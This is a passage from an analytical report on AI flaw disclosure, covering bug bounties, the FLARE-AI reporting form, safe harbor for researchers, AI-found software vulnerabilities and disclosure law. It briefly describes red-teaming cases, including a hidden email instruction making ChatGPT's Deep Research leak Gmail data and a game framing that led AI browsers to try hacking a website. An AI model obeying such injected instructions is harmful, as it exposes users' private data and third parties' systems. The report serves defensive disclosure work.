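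Anthropic rated its flaw slightly more severe than Microsoft had rated EchoLeak, but paid Guan only $100. Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026 set that amount for reports that lead to a documentation change, and treat flaws in its GitHub Actions tools as less important by default. The rules date from after the payment, so they don't establish why Guan received $100. Under them, a researcher who reported a similar critical flaw today could still earn very little.

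Anthropic told Guan that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". If so, a CVE that named a safe version could mislead users, because updating wouldn't protect them from every injection. That is a reasonable objection to such a CVE, but an advisory could still warn projects not to run the tool on text from strangers. Anthropic put this advice in its documentation, where people who had already installed the tool were unlikely to look. A commentary copied by ThreatCluster criticizes AI companies for this habit of quietly changing the documentation instead of fixing the underlying problem.

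Customers of hosted services also need warnings, even though they have nothing to install. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to Gmail, send private data to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw, called ShadowLeak, in early August, about two months after the report. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data would have left through OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. An advisory for such a flaw should give dates instead of version numbers, so customers know when their data was exposed and can ask the company to check its own logs.

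## FLARE-AI: sending one report to several developers

A company that repairs its own AI product has little reason to warn a rival whose product has the same flaw. In mid-2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a trick that worked on several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that convincing the model behind the browser that it was playing a game could lead it to try to hack a website. LayerX says the affected companies have fixed the problem, but a hobbyist who found the same trick might have told only one of them.

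FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) lets a reporter fill in one form and send the report to several organizations. It grew out of the argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Later that year, hundreds of people tried out structured flaw reports at the hacker conference DEF CON, where an independent panel settled disputes.

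*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy, sets out a fuller plan. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Under the plan, researchers would use a standard report, including figures on how often a bad output appears. Companies would offer safe harbor and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, set a period of secrecy and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and a way to send it, but not the center.

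### Twelve reporting systems compared

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers, two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Most of the others belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA or to public databases of AI failures. One, from the OECD, is a framework that some governments use internally and isn't yet open to the public.

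Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Nine provide a path to public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organizations. The forms range in length from seven fields, in OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, to 53, in the one from the research nonprofit MITRE.

The count of eight probably overstates how common coordination is, because a program qualifies if it has a process for contacting an affected supplier or a government agency. The eight include the programs of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

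The forms also omit details that companies need. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. Claude, for example, is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products. Most forms ask for just the model's name. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

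Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one.

Most of the organizations consulted were North American or European, and several, such as Google and Hugging Face, had staff who co-wrote the paper. The consultation is good evidence that the form suits specialists, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot would find the form or complete it.

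### One flaw and four forms

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an email makes Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT leak private data. She wants to tell all three developers, and also CERT/CC in case other companies' assistants have the same weakness. The table shows how many fields were on the forms she would use, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
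|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (on HackerOne) | 5 | 9 to 20 |
| Google (AI reward program) | 8 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
| OpenAI (on Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 |
| Four forms together | 30 to 31 | 49 to 68 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 |

With FLARE-AI, she has to fill in about a fifth as many required fields. She may save proportionally less time, because describing how to reproduce the flaw can take longer than filling in ten menus, and she can paste her description from one form into the next. The numbers may also have changed, since the Anthropic form in the comparison belonged to the unpaid program that the company has since closed to new reports.

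She could also send only the CERT/CC form, which has 13 required fields, and let CERT/CC contact the companies. For a clear security flaw, this is the fairer comparison with FLARE-AI, and it makes FLARE-AI's advantage much smaller. But CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities, while FLARE-AI also accepts complaints such as several chatbots giving bad mental health advice.

FLARE-AI saves more time as the number of recipients grows. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), who led the work on FLARE-AI, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Few people will spend that much time on a report without being paid.

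### How the form works

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report is.

| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
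| Harm has already happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm so far | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The email attack is a vulnerability if the researcher has tried it only on her own accounts. The form then asks her questions about possible attackers, such as what access they would need. Someone reporting a hazard doesn't see those questions.

People may still disagree about a report's type. The sample report in the *FLARE-AI* paper describes how researchers recovered part of an OpenAI model's weights by querying it. The report marks this as harm that has already happened, although the researchers were testing the system. Another reporter could reasonably have called it a vulnerability, which would change the total in a database that counts incidents.

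In the second step, the researcher selects the affected systems and can leave contact details. The form then shows the policies of those systems' developers under the heading "Potential policy violations". An early version said "Policy violations", but some of the experts thought this sounded as if the researcher was admitting to a violation.

The form asks about the kind of harm before asking for a description, so that the reporter knows what to describe. It also asks separately how serious the flaw is for one person and for society. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a great deal across millions.

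The result is a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A company's system can pick out the model and severity without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert the file for organizations, including CERT/CC, that use different categories.

In the last step, the researcher downloads the file and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on her answers, but she can change the list or send the file herself. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

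Once the report is sent, somebody has to get the companies to agree on a date for announcing their fixes. If OpenAI fixes the flaw behind the email attack in a week and announces it while Google is still working on its own fix, attackers will learn what to try on Gemini. The 2025 plan included a coordination center for this reason, and CERT/CC can do this job for the reports it receives. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review each report from FLARE-AI, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted, and issue a CVE where appropriate. CERT/CC is therefore probably the most useful recipient on the list for a flaw that affects several products.

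### Reports that involve child abuse imagery

Most reports are better with evidence attached, but attaching child sexual abuse material may be a crime. In many places the law makes no exception for good intentions, so a researcher who saves an image to prove that a model can produce it may break the law, and so may the company that receives it. A system that forwards such a report to a dozen organizations would expose all of them to the same legal risk.

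Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material in its reporting process, although Google sends people to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about such material in the first step and, if the report involves it, stops the normal report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Child safety experts named the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain as two such authorities.

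Some of these experts suggested that the reporter could also send developers a short notice naming the model and the type of risk, with no images, prompts or detailed description. FLARE-AI's stricter rule is safer for the reporter, but a developer may hear about the problem later, and only if the authority passes it on.

### What researchers risk and what companies fear

Looking for a flaw to report often breaks an AI company's terms of service. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. Such bans can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and some companies also block the person's credit card and email address.

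Besides the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main legal danger in the United States is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In the proposal's closest AI example, OpenAI accused the New York Times, not a safety researcher, of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit.

Much of the evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers, and the proposal omits most details to protect those researchers, so it doesn't show how common bans are. The conversations also left out people who were too worried to start their research. Those who went ahead reported choosing tamer subjects or sharing their findings only with friends, which helps neither the company nor its users.

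The proposal distinguishes a legal safe harbor, which protects against lawsuits, from a technical one, which protects against account bans. Under both, the company would not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power for themselves at the time.

Companies fear that people will present misuse as research. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent can always say he was testing it. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a later judgment of whether the person stayed within the rules, reported promptly and kept the details confidential. This works well for lawsuits, because a company could still sue someone who broke the rules. It works less well for blocking accounts, because the company has to decide while the requests are coming in. If it later finds that the person acted in bad faith, he will already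 have any answers the model gave him.

They suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval seems right for research on weapons and other very dangerous subjects, and appeals should be enough for most other research. A hobbyist without a university's backing would often have only the appeal.

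Companies have since accepted part of the legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues' survey later that year found that only about a fifth of AI companies had any written safe harbor.

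In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards, which meets one of the main demands made in 2024. But companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor also doesn't change a program's scope, so a company can promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to accept the report.

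Like CISA's sample wording, HackerOne's definition of safe harbor covers legal action but not account suspensions. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, either. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but testing an AI system for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend this protection to AI research.

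### Objections to sharing reports

Sharing a report widely makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before everyone has fixed it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early disclosure is riskier when a flaw affects several systems. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally, so an intruder can't steal them all from one place, though each recipient still keeps its own copy. It is also designed to give developers the technical details but incident databases only public information.

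The right amount of secrecy also depends on the flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluator Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately, partly to preserve its freedom to publish. This division is sensible because publishing a working attack helps attackers, while reporting that a chatbot gives biased answers mostly helps its users.

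A shared form could also multiply bad reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes have to cope with a large number of reports, many of them minor. Machine-written reports already overload security teams, as Leong (2026) describes in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. If 12 organizations each spend 20 minutes on a worthless report that may have taken five minutes to write, they lose four hours of work in total.

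Almost anyone can complete FLARE-AI's six required fields. Its labelled data should help recipients filter and group reports, but security researchers warned the team that slightly reworded copies of the same report could swamp the system. They recommended software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Sending doubtful reports to one coordinator first would also help, because only one organization would spend time on them, but it would delay the urgent ones.

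Companies may also not want competitors to learn about their flaws, since a rival could use a report in its marketing or study it to learn how a product works. This objection is weak when the rival has the same flaw, because the rival then has a good reason to fix the problem quietly. If only one company has the flaw, the objection is stronger, but the reporter can then send the report only to that company.

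Bug bounties may be a bigger obstacle to shared reports than rivalry between companies. A researcher who wants to be paid will probably still have to use each company's own program and follow its confidentiality rules. For example, the non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's private jailbreak program keeps members from freely sending what they find to OpenAI or Google. FLARE-AI is therefore most useful for flaws that nobody pays for, including many of the safety problems that companies exclude from their bounties.

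### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. The *FLARE-AI* paper describes choosing recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that only "a few organizations" had agreed to receive reports directly. For other organizations, the site produces the file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter has to send it herself. She writes only one report but still has to find out where to send it, although the site has a directory of 15 reporting systems.

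According to Carnegie Mellon University, one of FLARE-AI's working connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design, but that doesn't mean they accept its reports.

Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures and invited readers to submit a "first test report". Longpre and colleagues also leave it to later research to determine whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Knight compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that shows where many users are reporting an outage, but FLARE-AI keeps no reports by default, so the databases that receive them would have to show such patterns.

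In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, presented SAFE, another platform for sharing AI incidents, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*. Unless SAFE and FLARE-AI exchange reports, researchers will have another reporting form to choose from. A bill introduced in Congress in June would have NIST set common standards and run a central database. The bill might also provide the official backing that Chowdhury thinks such schemes need.

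## AI companies that report flaws in other people's software

AI companies now send flaw reports as well as receiving them. Their models can find vulnerabilities in other people's software, including free, open-source programs that much of the internet depends on. The maintainers of these programs, who are often volunteers, have to check each report and fix the real flaws. The AI company decides how long to keep a flaw secret and what to do if nobody replies.

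### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI first published rules for these reports in June 2025. By then, its systems had found zero-days in other people's software, according to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The table compares the September 22, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to reports it sends from January 1, 2027. Until then, it normally allows 90 days.

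| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open-source and commercial software, including products OpenAI uses itself | Open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has authorization to test |
| Human check | A security engineer reviews every report | A security researcher generally confirms each finding first |
| Deadline | None | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, with a possible 14 more |
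| Flaw under attack | OpenAI may publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| No reply | OpenAI may publish, or tell a body such as CISA | Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline |
| Publication | Usually only with the maintainer's consent | At the deadline or after a patch, with full technical details usually 30 days after the patch |

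Suppose Claude finds a critical flaw in a small image library and Anthropic reports it on January 4, 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by January 19, Anthropic will try to reach him through a coordinator. It will aim to publish on February 3 even if there is no patch, unless he is making progress and asks for more time. Under the old rule, it would have waited until April 4.

If OpenAI had found the flaw, its policy wouldn't set a date for publishing it. OpenAI could publish if it decided that the maintainer was unreachable or hadn't acted diligently, but it wouldn't have to. This is easier on maintainers, but a software company could delay publication for a long time by continuing to reply politely, and its customers wouldn't know they were exposed.

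Anthropic's deadlines depend on a flaw's severity, and it generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high therefore gets 15 more days. This creates a small incentive to understate severity, though a volunteer who knows the program may also be right that the flaw is less severe.

### Google's early notices

Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. A human expert checks its findings before Google reports them, according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw report within about a week of making it. Big Sleep joined the trial. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date, and the 90-day deadline (Willis, 2025).

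The notices leave out technical details, and Willis called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", CyberScoop reported. Other companies that use the product learn to expect a patch, but attackers also learn which product to examine. This information was of little use when an expert needed months to search a large program, and it is more useful to an attacker who can have a model do the search. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change.

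### Project Glasswing's results

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

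The public figures on open-source software are much less impressive. Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first the entry shows little more than a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

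Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity concluded that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Anthropic hadn't responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

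The count of 217 is probably too low. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives a higher figure for the same date, November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
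| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch two months earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. He suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. His own list, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. This supports a higher number of patches, although a CVE doesn't always mean that a patch exists.

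The choice of source matters most for the trend. VulnCheck reports only 15 new fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Neither figure includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, so 217 doesn't cover the whole project.

Even with the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. The share was about 6% in May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026). Maintainers were patching faster, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

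### How many of the findings are real

Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. VulnCheck thinks these results cast doubt on the 94.2% figure. But it also says the reports came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers before any human has reviewed them. Curl's results are therefore better evidence of the value of human review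 than of mistakes by the reviewers.

Claude also tends to overrate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have interrupted other work for many flaws that could wait.

### Why finding outruns fixing

Finding software vulnerabilities has quickly become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A company can also scan ten times as much code by running ten times as many copies of the model.

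The remaining steps still depend on people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the flaw, design a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release a new version. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. If each report took two weeks and the maintainer handled them one at a time, an average project would need 15 weeks and a project with 45 reports would need almost two years. Many flaws are less serious and quicker to fix, but the maintainer has to read each report to find out which ones.

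Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90-day window, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement, and, it admitted, its own reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had in fact asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the first reason had become much weaker for the older reports.

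Part of the backlog is at Anthropic, however. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report. The maintainers can't be blamed for leaving those unfixed.

Companies fixing their own code have moved faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans customers' code, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They can assign their own developers to the repair and don't have to negotiate disclosure with an outsider.

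### What maintainers say

On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source software security, that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. His message appears in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026). Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while he worked on them.

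Giving up secrecy would save the maintainers work, because they could discuss the flaw in the open, ask anyone for help and skip the private negotiations over disclosure dates. For a minor bug this is probably the best choice. For a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server, openness would give the details to attackers who could have found the flaw but hadn't yet looked.

Stanley also worried that a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw may leak it, because the company may train later models on the conversation. He acknowledged that there must be some delay before this happens, but he didn't know how long.

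In his reply, Jeffrey Walton passed on Anthropic's suggestion that maintainers use models to check reports, remove duplicates and draft patches. He added that a project needs very thorough tests before it relies on AI for this, since fewer people will be looking at the changes. Many small projects don't have such tests, and writing them adds unpaid work.

OSS Scanner moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It is optional, so maintainers who sign up have at least chosen the extra work, but it does nothing for the projects that are furthest behind.

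### Whether shorter deadlines help

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on November 16, 2026, explains the cut from 90 days mainly by the risk that someone else will find the same bug, which had also led Project Zero to shorten its deadlines. In 2025, OpenAI had also reasoned from the progress of its models, but it concluded that maintainers might need longer to fix bugs well, because it expected more of them and more complicated ones.

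Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but doesn't give a rate. Garrity's September review identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is better evidence of rediscovery than the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two to 1,670 in two months, according to VulnCheck's figures. Garrity took that rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. Findings that repeat an issue already known elsewhere count as "withdrawn", along with findings retracted for other reasons, and the ledger had only 419 withdrawn findings in total.

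The risk that an attacker will find the same flaw doesn't by itself justify an early deadline. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, and the maintainer needs two months to fix it. If the flaw stays secret, the attacker has a 19% chance of finding it before the fix. If the AI company publishes after one month, the attacker can read about the flaw and has a month to use it. The shorter deadline only helps if it makes the maintainer finish sooner. If the maintainer finishes in one month, the attacker's chance falls to 10%.

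Whether a deadline speeds up a late fix depends on why the fix is late. A software company that has put off a repair can usually assign more staff to it, and a deadline gives it a reason to. A volunteer with a full-time job and 40 other reports can do little to finish sooner, even under a deadline.

Publishing a flaw before a fix is in place can do great harm. Attacks on a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, began within nine hours of its disclosure, according to Markovic (2026) in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*. Most flaws attract less interest from attackers. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it credited Anthropic with finding, though it can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

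Anthropic makes some allowance for this. It includes a patch or workaround where it can, and agrees on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Before sending a large batch of reports, it also asks the project's maintainers how many they can handle. This eases their workload, but an attacker could rediscover the flaws Anthropic hasn't yet reported just as easily, and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report.

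A deadline also has little effect if the company doesn't keep to it. In June, VulnCheck wrote that 168 findings were about to reach the 90-day limit and called this the real test of Anthropic's policy. In November, Anthropic had still not disclosed some serious flaws that were past the limit, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. The delay may have been kind to the maintainers and safer for users, but it suggests that 30 days will often be too short.

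30 days seems right for a serious flaw in a product with paid developers. For volunteers, it's reasonable only if the report comes with a tested patch, so that they mostly just have to review it. The AI companies have the models and the money to prepare those patches, and reporting a flaw they can't yet help fix may be less urgent than reporting one they can.

### Weaknesses that no single company can fix

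In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway argues that vulnerability disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, according to an abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026). Her argument is most persuasive when a flaw has no single owner, as happened at the end of 2026.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

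An ordinary cryptographic bug is a mistake in one program, so a bank whose server has the bug can fix it by installing a patch. If the mathematics behind a cryptographic method is weak, even programs that use the method correctly have the weakness, and the method must be replaced. The bank cannot switch off the old method until both its server and its customers' browsers support a replacement.

NIST has already approved replacements, called post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. Developers still have to add them to their products, and organizations have to find every place where they use the old methods, including in machines that are hard to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical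 systems earlier. A 30-day deadline would be useless here, and Anthropic's policy already makes an exception for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

Instead of a vendor, the labs needed someone who could warn many organizations at once, which a government can do. On December 2, US agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without naming the companies. But a government may also want to use a weakness against other countries. The National Security Agency, which signed the warnings, both gathers foreign intelligence and protects American systems. Foreign companies and governments have to trust that it will put their protection first, or at least not delay it.

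The warnings were also inconsistent. In one, three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be true if an attack is difficult today but likely to get easier. An administrator deciding whether to cancel other work to replace her company's encryption would still want to know which warning to follow.

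Announcing the weaknesses without details gives defenders a reason to start fixing them before attackers have a method to copy. Saying nothing would have left most organizations on their old schedules, and publishing everything could have exposed systems that will take years to replace. The companies also argue that stopping such research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses and repair them quickly, but it also means that the details may not stay secret. A rival laboratory can learn from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that a current model can find them.

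The people who have to act lose the most from the missing details. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has approved a payment, and the statement doesn't say whether that mathematics is affected. Google's early notices at least name the product and the date the details will come out. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two labs and the officials they consult. Independent cryptographers can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, or suggest a cheaper defence than replacing everything.

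As a partial remedy, the labs could borrow from Anthropic's ledger. They could publish a hash of their results now, using a hash function unaffected by the weaknesses, and release the results once enough systems have switched algorithms. Outsiders could then confirm that the labs hadn't changed the results in the meantime. But a hospital that can't replace all its equipment in one year would still need to know which machines to start with, so the labs or the government would have to tell at least the manufacturers which algorithms are weak.

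## What the law requires on security and incident reporting

AI companies used to decide for themselves how well to protect their models and whom to tell about a break-in. Several laws now limit those choices. The laws took effect at different times and cover different companies, and some of the best-known documents on the subject aren't laws.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
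|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | Developers that sign it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty in force since September 11, 2026, most other rules from December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
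| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on January 1, 2027 | Mainly large developers of such models |
| UK code, ETSI standard and NIST guidance | Voluntary | Organizations that adopt them |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products in general, while the other laws deal specifically with AI. The EU delayed part of the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months and didn't withdraw anything already in force.

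### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the code of practice said they assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

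The article, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". It doesn't name specific controls or set a reporting deadline in days.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrections through its AI Office, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

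*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing details. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though signing isn't conclusive proof. Those that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Signatories first set a security goal, which specifies the attackers their protections should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats", defined as operations by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers have major hacking infrastructure but start with no access to the company. They are similar to the outside attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The goal must also cover any other attackers a company expects, given what its models can do. The developer of a leading model would almost certainly have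 to include foreign governments, although the code doesn't name them.

The code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers, senior researchers and AI models. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover threats from anyone who could request access to systems that process the model weights. A security goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the code.

The code then lists controls for reaching the goal:

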